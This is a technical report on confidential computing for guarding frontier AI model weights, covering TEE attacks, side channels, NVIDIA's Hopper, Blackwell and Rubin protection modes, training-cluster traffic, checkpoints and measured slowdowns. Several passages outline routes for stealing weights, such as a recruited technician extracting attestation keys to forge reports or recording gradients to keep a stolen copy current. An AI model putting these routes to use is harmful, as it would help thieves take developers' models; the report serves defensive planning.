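A developer that rents servers has to decide whether it can accept Intel's and AMD's condition that the operator keep attackers away from the hardware. A large cloud company with guarded buildings can meet this condition fairly easily. An administrator working remotely can't use an interposer, and a technician in the building might not control the host's software. The company can strengthen this separation by never giving one person both physical access to a server and control of its software.

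The condition removes most of the benefit of confidential computing when the provider is small or unfamiliar. Such a provider controls the building, the hardware and the host software, and may be able to take a server out of service for a week without anyone else noticing. Confidential computing then mainly protects the developer against outsiders who break into the provider's systems.

The manufacturers' reply is reasonable for a guarded site that the developer owns, because the developer controls who enters and confidential computing limits what a remote intruder can read. The broker should accept only the developer's own CPUs and should not be reachable from outside, which would block a forged report from someone else's server. The developer still has to worry about its own staff and about hardware altered before delivery, and both are outside the threat model of Sakurai's method.

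A state can defeat the condition altogether by recruiting a technician who has a legitimate reason to open servers whose CPUs are on the approved list. The server under attack would still pass the certificate check. The equipment costs almost nothing by a state's standards. The main obstacles are getting the technician enough time alone with the server and also controlling its host software.

One successful attack could be enough, because an attestation key from an approved Intel CPU would let the technician's employers forge reports elsewhere that carry an identity on the developer's list. Sakurai notes that the keys change with every security update to the CPU. A developer that requires the latest update would limit how long a stolen key is useful, although the technician could return to extract the new key.

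RAND's conditions for SL4 require a TEE that withstands physical attack. By their makers' own account, the Intel and AMD CPUs that protect NVIDIA's GPUs do not meet this condition. A developer facing an attacker with physical access would have to rely on cameras, alarms on server cases and a rule that nobody works on the hardware alone. It would also be sensible to disconnect any server opened unexpectedly and revoke its certificate before investigating.

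### Side channels and other attacks published in 2026

A side channel reveals information indirectly, for example through timing or patterns of memory use. Attackers can often exploit one without opening the server. Of the 2026 attacks, only those on CPUs clearly targeted confidential computing while it was in use. The attack on AMD's Milan CPUs is the most serious of these CPU attacks.

Another study, TDXRay, analysed side channels in Intel TDX with realistic workloads. In its notice *TDXRay* (12 May 2026), AMD maintains that the study reveals no new vulnerabilities in AMD's products. AMD recommends that developers write software whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Developers of encryption software already know how to do this, but doing it for everything a CVM does with customers' text would be much harder.

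The GPU attacks provide weaker evidence about confidential mode. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses memory so often that nearby bits change value. The attacker uses this to change the tables that determine which memory each program may use, and can then read or alter data anywhere in the GPU's memory.

The researchers demonstrated this on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that has no confidential mode and is from the generation before the H100. They also assumed that error correction was off. Some users turn it off because it can slow these GPUs by up to 10 percent and take up 6 percent of their memory.

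Error correction may not be a sufficient defence. In September, *GPUThor* (2026) presented a stronger form of Rowhammer designed for GPUs with error correction switched on. In October, *PAGE404* (2026) described a way to break the isolation between users of a GPU through page migration, in which the hardware moves blocks of data between memories. It is unclear whether either attack would work on an H100 in confidential mode.

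NVIDIA's design of that mode gives some protection. On the H100, a confidential GPU belongs to one CVM, so another customer cannot run a hostile program on the same chip. An attacker would have to get such a program into the developer's own CVM, and anyone who could do that might have easier ways to take the weights.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak between customers who use different GPUs in the same server. Both GPUs exchange data with the server's main memory. When one customer's model writes to many parts of that memory, the other customer's reads become slower, so the second customer can spy on the first just by timing their own reads.

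Song and colleagues used these delays to estimate the length of a model's answers, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5 percent accuracy, if its refusals were shorter than its normal answers. About a third of the attempts on newly started models failed because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began.

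The tests used models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on workstation and server GPUs from NVIDIA's RTX line. The customers were separated by process, container or user account, not by CVMs. The leak also requires a model that constantly sends data to main memory. A production system that sent data there only in short bursts did not reveal enough to be useful.

Confidential mode might not prevent this leak. It disables the GPU's performance counters, but the attack does not use them, and the bounce buffer is in main memory. The leak exposes information about customers' conversations, not the weights. Song and colleagues found that giving each customer separate memory controllers, the circuits that handle traffic to main memory, almost eliminated the signal. A frontier developer that rents whole servers would have no other customers on the machine to spy on it.

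## Blackwell and Rubin, 2024 to 2026: from one GPU to a full rack

The 2025 attacks concerned how confidential servers handle the data they are supposed to protect. Frontier developers also have a simpler problem because the first confidential mode protected only one H100 at a time, and a frontier model doesn't fit on one.

### How many GPUs a large model needs

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, needs 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of memory for its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the weights alone need at least 13 H100s. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so the developer would need two servers with a network between them.

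NVIDIA announced the next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024. According to NVIDIA's datasheet (2026), the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, has up to 13.5 terabytes of HBM. That is 187.5 gigabytes per GPU, so six GPUs could hold the example model. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 288 gigabytes for the later B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, so four would be enough. Rubin GPUs also have 288 gigabytes each.

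| System | GPUs | HBM per GPU | Total HBM | Left over after 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | The weights do not fit |
| B300 server | 8 | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | 1.3 TB |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 187.5 GB | 13.5 TB | 12.5 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 19.7 TB |

Much of the leftover memory holds the intermediate results that the model keeps for each customer conversation in progress. Whether the model fits also depends on how many bytes the developer uses to store each weight. The same model takes 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which only just fits in the B300 server, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, which fits in the H100 server.

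Protection for eight GPUs is therefore enough for some very large models, but not for one with five trillion weights at one byte each. Developers also spread models over more GPUs than the memory requires, because this can speed up responses. Those developers will leave the protection off unless it covers the whole rack.

### Protected PCIe, Hopper's partial answer

NVIDIA's first confidential computing mode for several GPUs was Protected PCIe, which runs on eight-GPU servers with the H100 or the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. One CVM controls all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that pass NVLink traffic between them. As with one GPU, data moving between the CPU and the GPUs passes through a bounce buffer in encrypted form. Data the GPUs send each other over NVLink is not encrypted.

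This is less risky than it sounds because the NVLink connections join only GPUs and switches that belong to the same CVM. No other customer is on them, and the host operating system has no ordinary way to listen in. NVIDIA builds the eight GPUs of such a server onto a single baseboard, so an eavesdropper would have to tap the board itself, which is harder than placing an interposer under a memory module.

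However, the switches can read all the traffic, so their firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB). The developer has to attest the switches as well as the GPUs.

A tap on NVLink would reveal the weights if the loading program sends them to one GPU and has it pass copies to the others, because those copies cross NVLink unencrypted. The program can avoid this by sending each GPU its share of the weights over the encrypted PCIe link. Once the model is running, a tap would mostly capture the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange, which contain information about customers' conversations.

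Intermediate results could in principle reveal the weights too. A typical layer of a model multiplies a list of *n* numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce an output *y* = *Wx*. An eavesdropper who recorded *n* independent inputs and their exact outputs would have enough equations to solve for *W*. The calculation would be much more complicated in practice, because GPUs round their numbers and may send only part of what the eavesdropper needs. The attack is theoretical and has not been demonstrated, but a state that kept a tap in place for months would have plenty of data.

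Nertney and Mandakolathur state in their August 2025 white paper that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but elsewhere in the paper they give Protected PCIe as an exception.

According to its August 2025 driver release notes, NVIDIA supported the mode only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches. Programs had to use NVIDIA's own library for communication between GPUs, and could not transfer data directly between GPUs over PCIe or use the switches to send one message to several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's performance measurement tools did not work either.

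Two problems from the single-GPU release of 2024 remained. The software could not replace its session keys without restarting the CVM, and an application crashed if it ran out of initialization vectors. NVIDIA seems to have fixed the first problem for single Hopper GPUs by then, because it told users to rotate keys often "in supported modes" and listed only Protected PCIe and Blackwell as lacking the feature.

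Some early firmware for the mode was also unreliable. In its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA advises against one version because it might make a GPU disappear from the server's PCIe connections during start-up. This gives operators a reason to turn confidential mode off, even though it isn't a security flaw.

### NVLink encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell can encrypt NVLink, but it is less clear when customers could use this, because two documents NVIDIA published in August 2025 conflict. The white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, lists a mode in which one CVM controls up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink between them as one that NVIDIA "currently supports". That month's release notes allow only one Blackwell GPU per CVM and describe the limit as temporary.

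The two documents probably differ because the white paper describes the chips and the release notes describe the software. Someone who bought an eight-GPU Blackwell server that summer had hardware that could encrypt NVLink, but no supported driver that would do it. The release notes are therefore the more reliable guide for planning.

The software followed within about seven months. On 3 March 2026, the American cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it had put confidential computing into production on NVIDIA's eight-GPU B200 servers, with encrypted traffic across NVLink and the switches. It used Intel TDX for the CVM and Intel Trust Authority for attestation. The source is Corvex's own press release, but it is consistent with NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, which lists the B200 and B300 servers as supporting confidential computing across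 up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

An eight-GPU configuration is therefore usable. It can hold the example model with one trillion weights and encrypts every link between the chips.

Outsiders know much less about NVLink encryption than about PCIe encryption. The white paper names the cipher used on PCIe and explains how the counters and tags expose tampering and replay, but it states only that the NVLink pathway is encrypted. It does not specify which component creates the NVLink keys, how often they change, or whether the switches decrypt the traffic passing through them.

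The role of the switches matters most. If the GPUs encrypt data for each other and the switches only forward it, a compromised switch can do little more than disrupt service. If each switch decrypts and re-encrypts the data, encryption protects the wiring, but the switch's firmware can still read everything, as with Protected PCIe. Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 can't settle which design applies, because the H100's single-GPU mode has no NVLink traffic to examine.

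NVIDIA has also published rules for Confidential Containers, a way of running workloads in small CVMs under Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine, so a developer can't protect four GPUs and leave the other four for ordinary work. This wastes hardware for small users, but it suits a frontier developer and keeps unprotected GPUs off the same NVLink connections.

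The same list includes AMD's Milan, which a developer should reject because of the May 2026 attack, so a CPU on the list is not necessarily safe to accept.

The RTX PRO 6000 is a cheaper Blackwell GPU whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package. Unlike on the H100, NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between the processor and its memory. This is consistent with Nertney's reason for leaving HBM unencrypted, and it shows that NVIDIA can encrypt a GPU's memory when it thinks the memory is exposed.

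### Inline encryption of the link between CPU and GPU

Blackwell was also supposed to remove the bounce buffer. Inline encryption lets the hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypt the data, so the GPU can read the CVM's private memory directly.

It depends on two industry standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts what travels over the link and detects changes to it. TDISP governs whether the CVM should let the device in at all. In outline, the two work together like this:

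1. The CPU's security firmware checks the GPU's identity over SPDM and agrees on keys with it for the link.
2. The GPU locks its configuration, so that the host can no longer change which addresses lead where.
3. The CVM examines the locked configuration and the GPU's measurements, and decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it accepts, the CPU allows the GPU to read and write the CVM's private memory. If anyone later alters the configuration, the GPU leaves this trusted state.

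The locking step is essential. Without it, the host could present a properly configured GPU for inspection and redirect its memory accesses afterwards.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, inline encryption requires a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU, and firmware and driver releases that support it. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also support passing the encrypted traffic through.

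The white paper is inconsistent about whether inline encryption works yet. It describes inline encryption as an alternative in both Blackwell modes, but near the end it says that systems can use it "in the future". The release notes are clearer, labeling every supported confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell as using a bounce buffer. In July 2026, NVIDIA still told developers to expect less bandwidth between CPU and GPU in confidential mode, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that bounce buffers remained the normal method.

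A developer should treat inline encryption as a hardware capability and wait to rely on it until a driver release lists it. Waiting means losing some speed and leaves the binding problem unsolved for longer.

### Rubin: one protected area for 72 GPUs

NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs, at the CES trade show in January 2026. NVIDIA listed rack-scale confidential computing among the rack's main features. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would have the rack from the second half of 2026.

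NVIDIA describes the result as a single security domain covering the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat went further, writing that the rack encrypts "every bus". That claim is probably too strong to plan around, because it's unclear whether "every bus" includes the connections between the processor and its HBM inside the GPU package.

The rack consists of trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, so there are 18 trays. A block of weights passes over several kinds of connection after it arrives in a tray:

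- The CPU decrypts the block in its main memory, as a CVM does on an ordinary server.
- The block then travels to a GPU over NVLink-C2C, a fast direct link that NVIDIA uses between its own CPUs and GPUs instead of PCIe.
- If another GPU needs the block, or results calculated from it, the data goes out through connectors at the back of the tray to NVLink switches, and from there into a different tray.

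NVLink encryption matters more in a full rack than in an eight-GPU server because the traffic leaves the board. A technician with a reason to work on the rack could reach a connector far more easily than a trace inside a circuit board.

The CPU's memory also matters more, because valuable data could be there all day on a Vera Rubin rack, whereas on an H100 server the weights pass through it while the model loads. NVLink-C2C lets programs treat CPU and GPU memory as one pool, and NVIDIA recommends moving customers' conversation data into the CPU's part when the HBM is full. Each CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, for a total of up to 54 terabytes per rack.

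Vera's memory comes in replaceable modules, which NVIDIA chose to make repairs easier. The 2025 interposer attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, also exploited removable memory, although of a different type. Whether a similar attack would work on Vera depends on how Vera encrypts memory, particularly whether writing the same data twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. The 2025 attacks all targeted Intel and AMD CPUs, so they don't show whether Vera is vulnerable.

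Attestation also gets harder as the protected area grows. Before releasing the key, a broker has to verify 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink switches, and confirm that they are all in the same rack. Intel's combined service accepts eight GPUs per request, so checking 72 would take nine requests. A single unchecked GPU could be enough for a thief, because the other GPUs would send it data as if it were trustworthy. A thief could also try to substitute a borrowed attestation report for any of the 72 GPUs.

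### Why Grace Blackwell racks had to wait

Blackwell also came in a 72-GPU rack, and many developers had these racks long before any Rubin rack existed. But Blackwell's confidential mode did not cover them at first, probably because of their CPU, Grace. In a comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera.

Grace therefore can't create the kind of CVM that shields the GPU's driver on Intel and AMD servers, so the host could read the driver's session keys. NVIDIA doesn't give this as the reason for the wait, but it follows from the H100's design.

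Supermicro's advertising obscures the difference. It promotes the company's Blackwell Ultra server and Grace-based GB300 NVL72 rack together under the heading "NVIDIA confidential computing" and lists support for confidential virtual machines among their key features. A buyer could easily conclude that the rack's Grace CPUs support these virtual machines.

### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a mode that does not use a CVM. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) reports in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) that the mode is for frontier developers who want to run models on dedicated servers they don't own. At the same time, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to two eight-GPU systems with x86 CPUs, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and the DGX Rubin NVL8.

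"Bare metal" means the customer rents the whole physical machine and installs their own operating system directly on it. There is no hypervisor, so a CVM isn't needed to keep one out. The GPU's driver can run in the developer's own host operating system without anyone else's software observing it.

The developer still needs attestation, because a dishonest operator could install a modified operating system or run the real one under a hidden hypervisor. NVIDIA says on its product page that developers operate and verify the environment and that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. According to 界面新闻, the mode combines hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access controls.

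Neither account explains how the mode keeps out the rest of the server. That is an important omission, because removing the CVM changes which parts of the machine the developer has to trust:

| Part of the system | With a CVM on Intel or AMD | On bare metal with Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's hypervisor | Present, but the CPU keeps it out | Absent |
| Operating system | The developer's, inside the CVM | The developer's, on the whole machine |
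| Server's start-up firmware and management controller | The CPU keeps them out of the CVM's memory | The developer has to trust them, or NVIDIA has to block them another way |
| CPU's main memory | Encrypted, though the attacks of 2025 weaken this | NVIDIA lists no confidential computing for the CPU |

A CVM should keep a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) away from the weights, but on bare metal the BMC could be much more dangerous. The data processing unit from Eclypsium's demonstration, which could read the server's memory directly, would be another route to the weights. The claim about the provider is true only if NVIDIA has closed these routes, and it may well have. But a developer should ask to see how, and should want the BMC's firmware included in the attestation report.

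Physical attacks could also be easier if Grace's memory is unencrypted. An attacker who managed to tap it could read the driver's keys, or the weights as they loaded, without needing TEE.fail's ciphertext matching.

So for a Grace rack in a building the developer doesn't control, Confidential Bare Metal is best seen as protection against remote intruders and the provider's ordinary administrators. That protection is still valuable, and the mode suits frontier developers, who rent whole racks anyway and prefer to manage their own software. The mode could be stronger on Rubin racks, because Vera's confidential computing might protect the CPU's memory as well.

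### Announced, supported and usable

The announcement did not mean that a developer could rent a protected rack that week. Google Cloud is the clearest case. On the same day, dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026) reported that Google's Vera Rubin racks would be generally available in November, but gave no date for the rack-scale confidential computing that Google "plans" to bring to bare-metal machines.

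ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, a Russian trade report, says that Google will be among the first cloud companies to offer the protection, and gives its GB300 NVL72 machines, which are Grace Blackwell racks, as an example. Grace Blackwell may therefore get a usable rack-wide mode before Vera Rubin, the newer rack that NVIDIA designed for it.

界面新闻 did not list the Vera Rubin NVL72 among the newly supported systems. This could mean that NVIDIA already considered it supported, or that its software was not ready. NVIDIA's product page describes the rack's confidential computing in the present tense, but the company's August 2025 white paper described Blackwell's eight-GPU mode the same way when the driver allowed only one GPU.

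Evidence from October 2026 showed that rack-wide protection had been announced, but not that customers could use it. Google did offer confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000 to everyone. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) had described these as a preview in April.

The table gives the earliest date by which each configuration appears in the record. "Supported" means that NVIDIA or a cloud company had released working software.

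| Platform | Protected links | Mode | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | CPU to GPU | CVM with bounce buffer | Supported from February 2024 |
| H100 or H200 server, eight GPUs | CPU to GPU; NVLink unencrypted | Protected PCIe in one CVM | Supported by August 2025 |
| B200, one GPU | CPU to GPU | CVM with bounce buffer | Supported by August 2025 |
| RTX PRO 6000, one GPU | CPU to GPU; GPU to its memory | CVM with bounce buffer | Supported from August 2025 |
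| B200 server, eight GPUs | CPU to GPU; NVLink | One CVM | In production by March 2026 |
| B300 server, eight GPUs | CPU to GPU; NVLink | One CVM | Supported by July 2026 |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Rack-wide, details unpublished | Confidential Bare Metal | Announced October 2026; planned at Google |
| Rubin NVL8 with x86 CPU | Details unpublished | CVM or bare metal, not specified | Announced October 2026 |
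| Vera Rubin NVL72 | CPU, GPU and NVLink, according to NVIDIA | Rack-wide protected area | Announced January 2026; no date for customer use |

### Traffic between racks

A rack is large enough to run most models but far too small to train a frontier one. According to IT-Online, Google says it can connect up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs (more than 1,100 racks) at one site and up to 960,000 (more than 13,000 racks) across several. NVLink connects GPUs only within a rack, so data moving between racks travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand, known as the scale-out network.

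NVIDIA's rack-wide protected area doesn't cover this network. According to NVIDIA's AI-generated summary of its architecture for confidential AI data centres, the company's Confidential Containers don't provide network or storage security outside the enclave.

This matters less when a model fits in one rack and serves customers from there. The weights then cross the network only while they load, as encrypted files, and afterward the network carries mostly prompts and answers.

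Training is different. Each rack, or group of racks, works on its own part of the data and calculates how every weight should change. The racks then combine these changes, called gradients, over the network. In the simplest method, the new weights are the old weights minus a small multiple of the combined gradient:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × *g*

Here *w* is the weights, *g* the gradient and *η* the step size. Someone who had stolen one early copy of the weights and knew the settings could keep that copy up to date by recording every later gradient, without breaking into the cluster again. In a common variation, each GPU stores only a slice of the model and the others fetch that slice when they need it, so the weights themselves cross the network many times an hour.

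The obvious remedy is to encrypt the traffic, but it is hard to do this quickly enough. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads data straight out of the GPU's memory, using a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. In the August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential computing, because the network card is outside the protected area. The data has to take a longer route:

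1. The GPU encrypts the data and writes it to the bounce buffer.
2. Software in the CVM reads the data and decrypts it.
3. The software encrypts it again with a key that it shares with the CVM on the other server, and writes it back to memory.
4. The network card reads the encrypted data and sends it.

A rough calculation shows that the CPU would run out of memory bandwidth before it had done any of the encryption. NVIDIA provides each Rubin GPU with network cards that can carry 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second. Each Vera CPU serves two GPUs, so it would have to handle up to 400 gigabytes per second. Writing every byte to the CPU's memory and reading it back twice, as in the four steps above, would take 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but Vera has at most 1.2.

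This is an upper limit, because no real training run keeps the network completely full and Rubin's direct link between CPU and GPU may permit a shorter route. But it explains why a developer would not want to send a large run's traffic through the CPU.

The alternative is to include the network card in the protected area. TDISP was designed for any kind of device, so a card that supported it could prove its identity, read the GPU's memory and encrypt the data itself. The developer would then have to trust the card's firmware. Tens of thousands of cards would need attestation and regular updates, and a flaw in one model of card could expose the entire cluster.

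Some network encryption protects data only on the cable, and each switch decrypts and re-encrypts it. This stops someone who taps the fibre between two buildings, but not an operator who controls the switches. To keep the operator out, the data has to stay encrypted from one protected area to the next. The SL5 draft requires encryption on all chip-to-chip connections, which would be hard to achieve any other way.

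### Storage and checkpoints

Large training runs fail often, so the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model from which the run can continue. A checkpoint is bigger than the finished model. For each weight, a common training method stores the weight itself and two running averages used to set the size of the next step, at four bytes each. A checkpoint for a model with one trillion weights is therefore 12 terabytes.

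A checkpoint is a more attractive target for a thief than the memory of 72 GPUs because it is a set of files that stays in one place. Besides what the thief needs to run the model, it contains the running averages, which would let them continue the training.

Encrypting these files is much easier than encrypting network traffic, because the cluster writes them only occasionally. Software inside the protected area can encrypt each part before it reaches the storage system, and a key broker can hold the key, so the storage operator can't read the files.

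Encryption alone doesn't stop the operator from supplying an old checkpoint instead of the latest one. The files would decrypt correctly, and the run would silently lose days of work or return to a version of the model that the developer meant to discard. The developer needs a signed record, kept elsewhere, of which checkpoint is the latest.

The broker's job is also harder for training than for serving customers. If each four-GPU tray runs its own operating system, a cluster of 80,000 GPUs has 20,000 machines that need keys. Every time one fails, its replacement has to pass attestation before the run can continue, while tens of thousands of expensive GPUs sit idle. Engineers will be under pressure to accept a machine even when its attestation is in doubt.

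Many people and programs also have legitimate reasons to open a checkpoint during training, such as testing the model or starting a variant of it. Each of those uses needs its own protected environment. Otherwise, a readable copy of the model ends up on a test server even though the racks are encrypted.

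## The performance cost, as measured from 2024 to 2026

A developer will leave confidential mode on for all its traffic only if it slows the GPUs very little. Published measurements of the slowdown range from zero to about 40 percent of a GPU's output, sometimes on the same chip. Most of the variation comes from the serving software and the workload tested, so a percentage means little without knowing both.

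### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model, on a B300 GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Yin and Wang work at Phala, the company behind dstack.

They also tested memory access, which was 9 percent slower. They think Blackwell, like the H100, leaves its HBM unencrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of protected CPUs and GPUs, states that Blackwell's B100 does encrypt it. Speed tests can't settle this, because dedicated circuits could encrypt memory with little delay.

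Communication between the CPU and the GPU accounts for most of the lost time on a single GPU. Data has to pass through the bounce buffer in encrypted form, which cut Yin and Wang's transfers to the B300 from 55 gigabytes per second to 11. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured about 10 on a B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They found that a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and that using 16 threads instead of one halved the speed. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second by running several processes, each with its own CUDA context.

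Slow transfers matter mainly while the model loads. After that, small delays matter more. The CPU directs the GPU by sending it one small program after another, and each dispatch is called a launch. Launches take longer in confidential mode, and Gu and colleagues suggest this is because a security engine on the GPU may have to fetch, check and decrypt the program's encrypted arguments before the program can start.

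If confidential mode added 5 microseconds to each launch, a 20-microsecond task would take 25 percent longer, but a 2-millisecond task would take only 0.25 percent longer.

On one B200, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time per launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12. With eight GPUs in the virtual machine, each launch took about 31 microseconds. They also wrote a test program that imitates a model producing one token for each of eight customers, which took 181 launches. Confidential mode raised its running time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, or about 20 extra microseconds per launch, so the earlier figure of 12 is a minimum and not a reliable average.

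A feature called CUDA graphs removes most of this delay by recording a sequence of launches once and letting the CPU start it with a single command. With the entire step in one graph, the test program was only 4 percent slower in confidential mode.

Real serving programs don't capture everything in one graph. vLLM, a popular one, splits the work at each of the model's attention layers and still makes about 185 submissions per token. With a small model and a batch of eight requests, its output on a B200 fell 33 percent, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

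Confidential mode also stops copies from overlapping with computation. A serving program normally copies the latest token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. Yin and Wang issued tiny copies in sixteen parallel streams and achieved no higher throughput than with one. vLLM's default scheduling relies on overlap, so it saves about 3 milliseconds per step in ordinary mode but wastes about 4 in confidential mode on the B300.

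Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown in vLLM mainly to launches, but Yin and Wang ruled launches out. They traced nearly all of the slowdown they measured to small copies, which took 44 times as long as normal when they went through newly allocated memory. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Yin and Wang served 128 requests at once, and confidential mode added 8.7 milliseconds to each step. At 12 microseconds each, 185 launches would account for only about 2.2 milliseconds of that.

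### Results on Hopper

The first detailed benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), made the cost look small. It tested models with 8, 14 and 70 billion weights on a single GPU. With one request at a time, the H100 lost 6.9 percent of its speed on the smallest model, 4.6 percent on the next and nothing measurable on the largest. The H200 lost 8.8, 6.2 and 2.3 percent on the same models. When vLLM chose the batch size, the losses were at most 3.2 percent on the H100 and 7.6 percent on the H200.

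The result for the largest model is less reassuring than it looks because the model ran so slowly. The team compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it then produced only about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100. They consider about 6 necessary for comfortable reading. At 2.5 tokens per second, each token takes 400 milliseconds, so an added delay of a few milliseconds barely changes the measured speed.

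*Confidential LLM Inference* reports a similar loss of 4.4 to 7.5 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on an H100 rented from Azure. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

In July 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* reported a much larger slowdown. Wang, Waqas and Smith, three engineers at Mozilla's Anonym, rented an H100 from Google and sent a steady stream of requests to two models. With confidential computing on, Mistral-7B's throughput at ten requests per second fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B, at five requests per second, lost 17.5 percent. The first token also took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive. The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the lower, confidential figure.

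Wang and colleagues also kept a fixed number of requests in progress and raised that number until output stopped growing. The larger model reached this limit at 32 requests in confidential mode and about 40 in ordinary mode. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for the first token was 21 seconds in confidential mode and 3 seconds in ordinary mode. A developer who had tested only under light load would not discover this limit until traffic peaked. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first, then testing with real traffic.

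They did not profile the server, so their data can't explain why they lost so much more performance than Zhu's team. Newer serving software may be part of the reason, because ordinary servers have become faster since 2024 by overlapping copies, which protected servers cannot do. When Yin and Wang tested an H200 with a 2026 version of vLLM, confidential mode lost 11 percent with overlap switched on in both modes, but only about 1 percent with it off in both.

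The largest performance losses on Hopper GPUs came from loading models rather than running them. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had three models of 7 to 8 billion weights take turns on one H100, with request patterns ranging from sudden bursts to a gradual rise and fall. Ordinary mode handled 45 to 70 percent more requests than confidential mode, which means confidential mode handled 31 to 41 percent fewer. With a 40-second deadline, the server answered about half of the requests on time in confidential mode and 70 percent in ordinary mode.

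Once a model was on the GPU, both modes processed requests at the same rate. The swaps caused the difference, because each one sent the new model's weights through the encrypted link. A frontier developer normally keeps one model on a server for days, so it would rarely encounter this slowdown.

### Results on Blackwell, before and after software fixes

Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 machine with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode cut the output of an 8-billion-weight model by 34 to 39 percent on one GPU running the standard release of SGLang, another serving program. The GPU spent much of its time waiting for copies. After they changed the software, confidential mode cut the output of a 72-billion-weight model by less than 1 percent in most tests and by 6.5 percent in the worst case.

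They then ran MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, on all eight GPUs. With 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time, they measured losses of 2.8 and 3.6 percent in two sets of repeated runs. On four GPUs the loss was 1.5 percent, and the output was 94 percent of that from eight.

The eight-GPU performance loss rose to 14.4 percent when the answer was only 256 tokens long. The GPUs have to exchange a lot of data over encrypted NVLink to process a prompt, and the resulting delay makes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

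Yin and Wang's B300 results were worse because they started with unmodified software. Two ordinary models lost 13 and 14 percent of their performance. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, lost 25 and 28 percent. A large model that received about one request per second lost only 1 percent, since the link to the GPU was idle most of the time. Most of these figures come from single runs because Yin and Wang had limited time on the machine, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

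Both teams recovered much of the lost speed with software changes:

- **Larger CUDA graphs.** Fewer separate launches reach the encrypted command path.
- **A separate thread for copies.** A second CPU thread waits for each token while the main thread prepares the next step. On one GPU, Asad and Grunseid cut the time per token from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, which matched ordinary mode.
- **No overlapping schedule.** Yin and Wang changed one vLLM setting and reduced a loss of 21 percent to 9 percent.
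- **Parallel loading.** By preparing eight CUDA contexts in advance, Yin and Wang cut the loading time of a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4.
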